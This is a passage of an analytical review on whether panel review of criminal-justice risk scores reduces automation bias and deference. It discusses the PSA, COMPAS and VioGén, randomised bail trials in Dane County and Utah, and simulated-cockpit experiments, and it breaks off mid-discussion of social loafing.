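# Does group review of automated risk scores reduce automation bias and decision deferral in criminal justice?

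## Risk scores, review panels and what it means to rely too much on a score

A risk score is a number or band, computed from recorded data, that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a new offence, a missed court date or serious harm to a victim. Police forces, courts, prisons and probation services use these scores to help decide whom to hold before trial, whom to release early, how closely to supervise someone and which victims to protect first. A person usually makes the final decision and may depart from the score. Critics worry that this person often won't, and that a busy officer who sees a "high" score won't check anything else. One proposed safeguard is to have the score reviewed by a panel instead of a single officer, with members from several services who each know something different about the case. Whether that helps depends partly on how scores go wrong and what counts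 as relying on one too much.

### How developers build a score, and what "high risk" means

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in many parts of the United States use before trial, illustrates the procedure well because its makers publish the factors and the points. *How the PSA Works* sets out the steps. It is published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. APPR reports that in 2013 the funder Arnold Ventures assembled 1.5 million pretrial records from nearly 300 jurisdictions, and that about half the records were fit for analysis. Researchers searched these for the factors that best predicted what people did after release, and kept nine: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, earlier convictions (misdemeanour, felony and violent, counted separately), recent and older failures to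 appear in court, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

Each factor adds points, with more points for factors more strongly linked to the outcome. Software totals the points separately for failure to appear, any new arrest and a new violent arrest. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) bars staff from calculating the totals by hand or merging the three results into one. The weights seem to come from logistic regression, an old statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges. A local table, the Release Conditions Matrix, then matches scores to conditions of release. The table is a matter of policy, so two counties can set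 quite different conditions for the same score.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial US tool, dating from 1998, that scores people on a long list of risks and needs for decisions on pretrial release, sentencing, supervision and treatment. Its formula is a trade secret, and experts disagree about what kind of formula it is. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, class it as machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a simple weighted sum. The developer's manual fits the second view better, since it describes the two main recidivism scales as linear equations.

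COMPAS ranks a person against a norm group, a reference sample of people already in the justice system, and reports the rank in tenths, or deciles. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), which the developer Northpointe wrote for front-line staff, counts deciles 1 to 4 on the recidivism scales as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A "high" score therefore means that someone ranks in roughly the top three-tenths of the norm group, not that they have a particular probability of reoffending. Each agency picks its norm group from a list of eight, and Northpointe warns that if the group contains very violent people, a low decile need not mean a low risk of violence.

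Attaching a probability to a risk band requires following people up. Lansing (2012) did this for people on probation in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*. According to DCJS, the state's criminal justice services agency, police rearrested 16.9% of the low band, 32.7% of the medium band and 53.8% of the high band. "High risk" in New York thus meant slightly more than an even chance of being rearrested for any offence. In OASys, the assessment that probation staff in England and Wales complete, "high" means that there are identifiable signs of serious harm and that the harm could happen at any time. People from two services can therefore use the same word in one meeting and mean different things.

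### False positives, false negatives and AUC

Suppose an officer treats the high band in New York as a forecast that the person will reoffend. Then 46.2% of the people in it are false positives, people whom the forecast marks as future offenders and whom the police do not rearrest. If the officer treats the low band as a forecast of no rearrest, 16.9% of the people in it are false negatives. (The *false positive rate* has a different denominator. It is the share of all the people who do not reoffend whom the score nonetheless flags.)

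Lowering the cut-off for "high" risk catches more of the people who will reoffend but also flags more of those who won't. Durham Constabulary in England used a tool called HART between 2018 and 2021. According to Kent and colleagues, its designers deliberately accepted more false positives, which they called "cautious errors", to get fewer "dangerous errors". Kent and colleagues also point out that if a score of 29 is low and 30 is medium, two nearly identical people get different labels and perhaps different treatment.

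Plain accuracy, the share of correct forecasts, is a poor guide to a tool's quality when the event is rare. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts no offence is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the AUC, or area under the curve, which does not depend on any cut-off. The AUC is the chance that, in a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the person who reoffended has the higher score. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The New York study found an AUC of 0.71, so, leaving ties aside, the score ranks the wrong person higher in about 29 of every 100 such pairs. That is ordinary for the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with values from 0.64 to 0.73, and another of sentencing tools with values from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies.

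AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk by half. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match actual reoffending rates, for example whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk reoffend. Few validation studies report calibration.

Errors can also fall unevenly. ProPublica, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), compared scores with two years of outcomes for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to get a wrong high score, while white defendants more often got a wrong low one. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* gives the main reply, which is that differences in recorded offending produce this pattern even when a given score means the same thing for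 everyone. Some invented numbers make the reply easier to follow. Let 60% of the high band and 20% of the low band reoffend, in both of two groups of 100 people. The first group has 50 people in the high band, so 20 of its 60 non-offenders carry a wrong "high", a false positive rate of 33%. The second has 20 people in the high band, so 8 of its 72 non-offenders do, which is 11%. Nobody rigged the score, and the rates still differ threefold. The same arithmetic binds a panel that sorts people into bands, as long as its predictions are imperfect too. (None of this clears the underlying data. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests will inherit that.)

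Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data (age, charges, past convictions), and a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant factors that no database holds. ε is noise, meaning things that influence the judge but predict little, such as demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The argument for letting a judge depart from the score is that the judge can take U into account, but this also lets in ε, and a panel brings in more of both.

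### The panels

A parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence in the community. A prison treatment board is a meeting of prison staff, typically psychologists, educators and social workers, that decides or proposes a prisoner's regime, programmes and leave. Under the British Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA), police, probation and prison services jointly manage people with convictions for sexual and violent offences, and bring in health, housing and social services for the harder cases. At a Multi-Agency Risk Assessment Conference (MARAC), local services share what they know about victims at high risk of serious domestic abuse and agree a plan to protect them. Of these, only MAPPA and MARAC meetings are multi-agency panels in the strict sense of several services working on one case together. A parole board works much like a tribunal, and a treatment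 board's members share an employer, so evidence from either applies only partly to multi-agency work.

The panel's place in the process also matters. Kent and colleagues describe how British police grade domestic abuse cases with a questionnaire called DASH. Its designers meant it to structure a conversation with the victim, but the grade now decides which cases go to a multi-agency panel called a MARAC, and victims graded standard or medium typically get little or no specialist follow-up. If an officer wrongly grades a victim as medium, the panel may never see the case. Even a panel that deliberates well can therefore catch mainly the grades that are too high, because cases graded too low mostly don't reach it.

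### Deference, automation bias and their relatives

Deference means following the score instead of one's own judgement of the case. It can be sensible, as when an officer follows a tool on a kind of case where she knows it performs better than she does.

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe this use of the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output although other available information contradicts it. For example, a judge detains a man with a high score even though the file shows that two of the convictions behind it belong to somebody else. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because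 the machine did not flag it. For example, nobody opens a neighbour's report of threats because the score is low.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Six times in 100 events the aid stayed silent when it should have spoken up. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not, and they followed the aid 3.92 times out of six anyway. Yet the group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. People can show plenty of automation bias and be better off with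 the machine than without it. (A student at a flight simulator with several tasks running at once is a long way from a parole hearing, so the experiment shows that the errors are real and tells us little about how common they are in court.)

An override is a recorded decision to depart from the score or from the action it recommends. Over-reliance is the share of wrong scores that decision-makers follow, and under-reliance is the share of correct scores that they depart from. Neither measures why decision-makers acted as they did, so an officer who studies a case carefully but makes the same mistake as the score adds as much to over-reliance as one who accepts the score without studying the case.

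Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is a reluctance to use a tool's advice even where the tool does better than the person. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) discuss a harmful case of algorithm aversion alongside automation bias, using the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as their example. Selective adherence means following the score when it fits what the decision-maker already believes about the person, or about people of that sort, and setting it aside when it doesn't. For example, an officer might accept high scores for young men from one estate and explain them away for everybody else. This is harder to spot because his overall rate of following the score could look normal.

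Some writers use "decision deferral" to mean handing the judgement over to the machine, while others use it to mean postponing the decision or passing it to someone else. From here on, *deference* means the first and *deferral* means only the second. One can rise while the other falls. An officer who defers to the score may close the case quickly, while an officer who distrusts it may adjourn, ask for another report and refer the case upwards. A panel might well reduce deference and increase deferral, which would be hard to notice if both had the same name.

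### Why frequent agreement proves little

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a score gives the right answer in 700. Two officers see the score and decide.

| | Follows it when right (700 cases) | Follows it when wrong (300 cases) | Agrees with the score | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 650 | 150 | 80% | 80% |
| Officer B | 560 | 240 | 80% | 62% |
| Always follows | 700 | 300 | 100% | 70% |

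In a yes-or-no case, an officer who departs from a wrong score gets the right answer. Officer A is therefore right 800 times, 650 by following the score and 150 by departing from it. Officer B is right 620 times, 560 by following the score and 60 by departing from it. Both officers agree with the score equally often, so an inspector who looked only at agreement could not tell them apart.

B follows the score in 80% of cases both when it is right and when it is wrong, so B's overrides are no better than random. A overrides more selectively, following the score in 50% of the cases where it is wrong (over-reliance) and rejecting it in 7% of the cases where it is right (under-reliance). For B the figures are 80% and 20%. B would do better by never overriding the score, because B gets 62% of cases right and the score alone gets 70%. Yet that would raise B's over-reliance to 100%, when a rate of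 80% already seems to be a reason to trust the score less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same contradiction in published experiments. People with a machine's advice did worse than the machine alone, which suggests too little reliance, but most of their losses came from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests too much.

Guo and colleagues define reliance more strictly, measuring it only in cases where the person's own answer differs from the machine's. They write it as γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H), where a is the final decision, y^AI is the machine's recommendation and y^H is what the person would have decided alone. When the two agree from the start, the final decision can't show whether the person relied on the machine. Officer A's row in the table would look the same if A had never opened the score and had good judgement.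 Measuring deference requires A's answer from *before* the score appears, which ordinary case files seldom contain.

Guo and colleagues then split the loss into the part that comes from following the machine too often or too rarely overall and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases. The gap between A and B looks like the second kind, since both follow the score equally often. A panel would therefore have to be better at picking which scores to override, because merely overriding more often would not correct either officer's mistakes.

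Another of their objections applies to the simple counts defined above. Suppose a score has a nine-in-ten chance of being right on some type of case, and the officer knows nothing that would improve on it. Following the score is the correct policy, but the count will still record over-reliance one time in ten, only because the score turned out to be wrong. The count is therefore useful for comparing an individual with a group on the same cases, but it is a poor basis for blaming anyone for a single decision.

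Departures from a score are ambiguous too. A judge at sentencing has to weigh retribution and deterrence along with risk, and may imprison someone with a low score because the crime was serious. This looks like under-reliance when departures are counted, even if the judge fully believed the score.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

These tallies require knowing which scores were right, and outside the laboratory often nobody knows. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if a judge releases that defendant. The problem applies to bail decisions where a high score recommends detention.

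| Score | Decision | Was the score right? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Detain (follows the score) | Unknown |
| High | Release (departs from it) | Known later |
| Low | Release (follows the score) | Known later |
| Low | Detain (departs from it) | Unknown |

The top row includes people whom a judge jailed because of a wrong high score, the error that worries critics most. Field data can't show this error. They can show over-reliance only when a judge trusts a wrong low score and the person reoffends. The tools are built from data with the same gap. Half of the PSA's 1.5 million records were unusable because the person stayed in jail or the file was incomplete.

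Decisions can change the outcome as well as hide it. When police in England and Wales give a sex offender a high priority rating, he may receive more home visits, stricter licence conditions or a referral to MAPPA. Kent and colleagues note that if he then commits no offence, the data will record a false positive even if the visits prevented one. In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) had to correct for this before they could judge officers' forecasts of serious repeat abuse. Even with the correction, the forecasts were poor, and in some cases worse than chance.

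Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes by assumption, for instance by giving each detained person the reoffending rate of released people with the same score. This fails if judges detained them for good reasons that are not in the data (U). *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) applies five such methods to models that predict failure to appear, and acknowledges that all such methods rest on assumptions nobody can verify.

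A randomised trial can show which of two ways of making decisions leads to fewer mistakes of each kind, even though it can't identify over-reliance in individual cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 defendants are randomly assigned to a single judge and 1,000 to a panel. The judge detains 300, and 100 of those released reoffend. The panel detains 250, and 110 of those released reoffend. We don't know how many people in either group would reoffend if everyone were released, but random assignment should make that number, T, about the same in both. The judge has then detained T − 100 people who would have reoffended and 400 − T who would not. The panel has detained 360 − T who would not. T cancels when we subtract one figure from the other, so the panel needlessly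 detained 40 fewer people, while 10 more of those it released reoffended. D'Amour adds that when the score acts alone, with no human involved, the same comparison gives only upper and lower limits rather than an exact difference.

This method assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how people reached it, which may not hold for panels. If a panel's meeting also leads the housing officer to find the defendant a flat, then release by a panel differs from release by a judge. For this reason, and because such trials are rare and expensive, much of the research on reliance uses either old cases in which the court released the person or artificial tasks with a known answer.

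### The argument for a panel

As a chain of premises, the argument for giving the score to a panel runs as follows. It needs every link.

1. **Single officers follow wrong scores too often.** If they don't, a panel has little to fix. The premise is open to dispute: Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the field evidence on judges.
2. **More people means more checking.** Five members should between them open more of the file than one officer does. The threat here is social loafing, which means making less effort on a shared task than one would make alone.
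3. **Panel members bring independent judgement and different information.** Five people who have all read the same summary, with the same score at the top, may amount to not much more than one reader.
4. **Discussion uses that information.** The one member who knows that the defendant has just lost his home has to mention it, and the others have to give it the right weight against the score.
5. **The gain is not lost to delay or diluted responsibility.** A better decision that arrives after the assault has protected nobody, and members who each assume that the group will answer for the result may take less care than an officer who signs alone.

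## How far single decision-makers follow risk scores

The argument for a panel starts from the claim that an officer or judge working alone follows wrong scores too often. Most of the direct evidence comes from American courts, and it mostly shows judges not following the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise this research around three questions: whether the tool's scores track what people later do, whether it predicts better than a person working without it, and whether giving it to a judge changes what the judge decides. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next, because a tool can predict fairly well but still do worse than an experienced judge, or it can do better than a judge who never reads the score.

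For Premise 1, which concerns the last question, they find "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. Some of the evidence is weak. In a meta-analysis they cite of 22 observational studies, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used a tool, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They also report frequent overrides, but a count of overrides can't show how much scores affect decisions. That requires comparing decisions made with and without the score.

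### The trial in Dane County

The best-known comparison is a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Shortly after an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person may leave on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must first deposit cash. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The printout showed the scores, the criminal record behind them and a recommendation. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes the lawyers added facts about the person's job, family or record.

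Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, drawn from interim data that cover about 40% of the trial's cases. In the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues printed in a 2024 preprint of the paper, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it. Without a control group, that would look like a lot of deference. But the decision also matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where the judge *never saw it*. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges with the score followed it. That seems to be the figure for the cases without it.)

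These two figures allow a rough estimate of reliance in the strict sense, which counts only cases where the person alone would have disagreed with the machine. Without the printout the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases, and with it in 24.5%. The printout therefore changed a little under one in five of the decisions that it could have brought into line. (This is a net figure. If the printout also pushed some decisions away from the recommendation, it affected more of them than that.)

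The judge followed the tool's recommendation more often with the printout, whether the tool recommended cash bail or a signature bond. When it recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. The two shifts almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail was about 25% in both groups, which hides most of the score's influence.

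Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the changes improved the judge's decisions. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have been rearrested after release on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person was rearrested. They found no significant difference between the two randomly assigned groups in total mistakes or in either kind. Moving towards the score therefore seems to have worsened about as many decisions as it improved. They also looked separately at cases where the judge rejected the recommendation, and found no clear sign that the printout helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject.

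This gives some support to a weaker form of premise 1. The judge seldom deferred to the risk scores, and was not particularly more likely to defer when a score warranted it.

More deference to the tool would probably have done harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail. The judge alone does better than the tool alone if one considers a needless cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a rearrest. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any weighting they tried. They present these results as an illustration of their method because the data are interim.

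*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report on the full trial, whose findings are consistent with the interim results. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it wasn't, so the score had some influence. Yet the rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the printout and 27% without it, and missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly.

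Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have ranked people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The choice between cash and signature bail may also have little effect, since they estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, even a large improvement in the judge's decisions would barely change the rate of new crime. This second problem does not affect the error counts in the interim analysis, because they depend only on how people would behave if released on a signature.

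### One judge, and a score that came and went

Raji and Liu (2025) state in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in this trial, and the interim analyses also describe the same judge deciding with and without the score. Griffin and colleagues write of "Commissioners" in the plural, so others may have sat in the full trial. The 1,891 cases give a fairly precise estimate of how this judge used the score, but they can't show how much judges differ. In a court with 20 judges, for example, two might copy the score and five might never look at it.

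Raji and Liu also object that the usual analysis assumes that seeing a score in one case does not affect how the judge decides the next. This objection would apply even to a trial with 100 judges. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who gets a score in only half the cases may settle on a routine that works without it and ignore the score when it does arrive.

One model of deference uses a probability J that the judge follows the recommendation when it conflicts with the judge's own view. In the simplest version, J is 1 if the share of past cases that came with a score exceeds some threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.6, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases will find almost no influence, but the judge will follow the score every time once the court adopts the tool for every case. Real judges won't behave so mechanically, but the example shows how a well-run trial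 could underestimate deference in everyday use.

Raji and Liu also model reasons why a tool's influence on judges might fall. A judge who sees many "high risk" results may run out of capacity to act on them, and one who learns of the tool's mistakes may stop trusting it. They explore these hypotheses by simulation with the Dane County data but do not test them on judges. The little field evidence available points towards fading influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study of a Virginia sentencing tool in which Stevenson and Doleac found that the recommendations affected sentences less over time. This is hard to reconcile with the worry that judges become steadily more dependent on such tools.

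### Utah, where judges were harsher than the tool

A newer trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, put judges in conditions that ought to favour deference. The judge made the first decision on bail from a computer file, with no hearing and no lawyers (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal record the judge chose to look up. It also included the PSA for a random half of defendants. The analysis covers 9,855 cases.

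The percentages below follow from the shares that the two research teams published.

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge sets cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Judge sets cash bail although the tool recommends release without it | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |

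Utah judges went against 72% of release recommendations when they could see them, compared with about 80% when they couldn't. By the same rough calculation as before, seeing the score changed about one in ten of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. This suggests that even hurried judges don't simply copy the score, at least when it favors leniency.

Whether the change was an improvement depends on how harmful one considers cash bail. Imai and colleagues score each decision by adding the harm of a new crime, the harm of bail itself and a penalty for "regret", for instance when a judge demands cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. If bail is assumed to do little harm, the data often don't show whether judges decide better with or without the PSA. The more harmful one considers bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges do better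 with the PSA, mainly because it made them more lenient. Someone who opposes needless detention should therefore want these judges to defer to the PSA more.

The same nine factors produced recommendations that were generally harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah, though the two places also use different tables to turn scores into recommendations. Following a rule such as "be more sceptical of the score" would have spared some people needless cash bail in Dane County but imposed it on more people in Utah.

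### Experiments with known answers

The participants in experiments on old cases are usually members of the public recruited online, so the results are a reasonable guide to how people treat a risk score but a poor one to how often judges err.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked such participants to forecast defendants' behaviour with or without a computed score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw the score forecast more accurately than those who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the score alone, so some of them must have departed from the score when it was more accurate. The score also led people to raise their estimates more for black defendants and to lower them more for white defendants, which looks like selective adherence.

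In another experiment in the review, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants who received a machine's advice changed their forecast in only 7% of cases. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) looked for anchoring, which is the habit of starting from a number one has been given and adjusting too little. They found that their lay participants did not anchor on the score. (Most cases took those participants less than ten seconds, so neither the score nor the case file can have had much of their attention. Whether a panel should see the score before or after forming a first view remains a fair question.)

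Professionals may behave differently from lay people. Portela, Castillo and colleagues compared online volunteers with a group of students and practitioners, some of whom used RisCanvi, the Catalan prison service's risk tool, in their work. Participants forecast returns to prison with and without help from a machine-learning version of the tool. The students and practitioners made better forecasts than the volunteers. The tool again improved forecasts in every group, which suggests that its influence is not always a problem. In later discussions, the professionals rejected a fully automatic system but valued the tool for training and for double-checking hard cases.

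The other study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), is perhaps the closest thing to a direct test of premise 1 outside a laboratory. It examined staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault had caused their system to display some incorrect scores. The researchers could work out the correct scores, so they could see how staff treated the faulty ones. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

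Presumably they could do this because they had the call and the family's records in front of them, so a score that didn't fit stood out. A miscalculated score is easier to catch than a correctly calculated one that happens to be wrong about a particular family. In the second case, the records support the score, and any contradicting information may be held by a school or a doctor who isn't on the call. The finding therefore weakens the claim that professionals follow scores blindly, but it doesn't show how well they catch errors that the call and records don't reveal.

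### What Spain's 95% can show

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers a standard set of questions about the case, the system computes a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the woman gets. The officer may raise the computed level, but Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept it in 95% of cases. Critics of automated policing quote this figure more often than any other.

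This may well be automation bias, but we can't tell from the rate alone, because we don't know how often officers would have chosen the same level without the system. Officers with many cases have a strong incentive to accept a ready-made answer, and a wrong low rating could leave a woman without protection. The judge in Dane County agreed with a hidden score 70% of the time, and nobody has the equivalent figure for Spain. The system has changed few decisions if officers working alone would have chosen the same level in 90% of cases, but many if they would have done so in 60%.

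The officer also fills in the questionnaire from which the system computes the risk level. An officer who thinks the woman is in grave danger can resolve every doubtful question in that direction, get a high rating and then agree with it. Counting overrides doesn't capture this influence on the rating. Like any agreement rate, the 95% figure also includes agreement with both correct and incorrect ratings.

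The Spanish authorities could measure how much officers defer to the system by asking a random sample of them to record their own assessment of the risk level before seeing the system's.

### When people do worse without a score

British police have hardly any algorithm to defer to when they grade cases using the DASH questionnaire. No formula turns the answers into a grade, so each officer decides it from the answers and personal judgement.

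Grogger (2024), in *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, analysed about 154,000 incidents that Greater Manchester Police recorded between 2014 and 2019, all involving a man and a woman in an intimate relationship. He checked whether a further call for serious violence or a sexual offence followed within 12 months. The officers' grades had an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Officers had not graded 88.8% of the cases that turned serious as high risk, so most of the victims in danger would never have come before a multi-agency risk assessment conference (MARAC). Together, the AUC and the 88.8% figure imply that officers gave the high grade to about 11% of the cases that later turned serious and about 8% of those that didn't, a difference that is close to useless for deciding whom to protect.

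Statistical models did better, though still not very well. Models that used administrative records, including histories of abuse and crime, reached an AUC of up to 0.64 and missed as few as 24% of the serious cases. The AUC is the fairer comparison, because Grogger trained the models to weight a missed case 5 to 15 times as heavily as a false alarm, so they catch more cases partly by flagging more people. Adding the questionnaire to the records hardly helped. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021) had already found much the same in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*. They suggested using criminal histories to prioritise incoming calls and a better questionnaire to weed out the false alarms.

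Protecting a victim can prevent the predicted violence and so make a good forecast look like a false alarm. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, by Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, corrects for this and still finds that the forecasts were poor. In his talk, Grogger estimates that the services that come with a high grade had almost no effect on serious repeat violence, which suggests that there was little to correct.

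The officers tended to give too much weight to the most striking features of an incident, such as an injury or a threat to kill, and too little to the abuser's problems with drink or drugs, which are common and do predict further violence. Grogger points out that officers get little training in risk assessment and almost no feedback on how their cases turn out, so they have few chances to improve.

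If a police force gave these officers a computed score, they would start deferring to it, and with an AUC of 0.64, many of the scores would be wrong. Victims would probably still be better off if officers followed the scores, because the alternative is a grade that contains almost no information. A reform that only reduced deference would remove that gain.

Grogger leans towards algorithms over the judgement of police and judges. He cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms at least matched human judgement about three-quarters of the time, and recent work in which people who overruled an algorithm usually made things worse. However, the Dane County judge seems to have done better than the PSA, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) in which some judges beat the algorithm they were overruling. Those judges were less likely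 to release people whose files showed aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of what someone will do on release.

Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier found a similar split among the British officers. Using information from outside the questionnaire improved the forecasts of the more skilled officers but worsened those of the less skilled. In both studies, more information helped only when people knew which parts of it mattered.

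Premise 1 is therefore most plausible where staff are busy, the score comes with a default action and the facts that contradict it aren't in the file. VioGén may be such a setting, although an agreement rate alone isn't enough to establish this. The premise is doubtful as a general rule in American bail courts, where judges reject many recommendations and the more common failure may be rejecting the wrong ones. In British domestic abuse policing, the larger fault is relying on an officer's unaided grade when the force's own records would support a better one. To improve on all of these, a panel has to make some decision-makers trust the score less and others trust it more, depending on the case.

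## What a second person adds to checking a machine

A panel can correct a wrong score only if somebody on it compares the score with the rest of the file. Premise 2 is that several people will do more of this than one person would. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies in which people supervise automated equipment, such as cockpit instruments or chemical plant controls. This evidence gives the premise little support, except where each person expects feedback on their own work.

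The hope that a second person will catch the first person's mistakes comes from engineering. If components fail independently one time in ten, two will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand. People's mistakes are less independent because each person knows the other is there.

### Pairs in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's NASA report includes a second experiment with simulated flights, which she and three colleagues later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Of the 144 students who took part, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In a pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As in the first experiment, the computer aid gave each crew six chances to make each type of error.

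Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Neither a second crew member nor the prompt significantly changed either number. Training about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 in the group that could check and 3.31 in the group that had to check, but it had no effect on omission errors. Perhaps it is easier to remember to doubt an instruction that has just appeared than to keep looking for something nobody has mentioned.

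A rough calculation suggests that the experiment could have missed only a modest benefit from adding a co-pilot. An average of 3.25 out of six means following about 54% of the wrong instructions. If a co-pilot had independently caught errors at the same rate, and the pilot had listened, pairs would have followed about 29%, or 1.8 out of six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large, but it might have missed an average reduction of half an error.

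The multiplication problems may have kept the co-pilots from helping much, and a co-pilot who noticed something still had to tell the pilot. Two-person crews of real pilots also showed automation bias in a companion NASA study, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

### Why people check less together

Skitka counted errors but did not record how often each person looked at the instruments, so the result can't show whether crew members were slacking. Social loafing is a likely explanation. In experiments from 1989 that Skitka cites, people working in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

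The psychologists Karau and Williams propose that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect the result. One careful person can usually catch a machine's mistake, so a second person may well feel unnecessary. People loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner performs well and when everyone contributes the same thing.

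Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, at the Technical University of Berlin, measured checking directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). They had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, such as "temperature high", and participants could verify each one by opening two readings. They also had two other tasks. Some participants worked alone, while others had a partner behind a partition, could not talk to that partner, and knew that only the pair's joint result would count.

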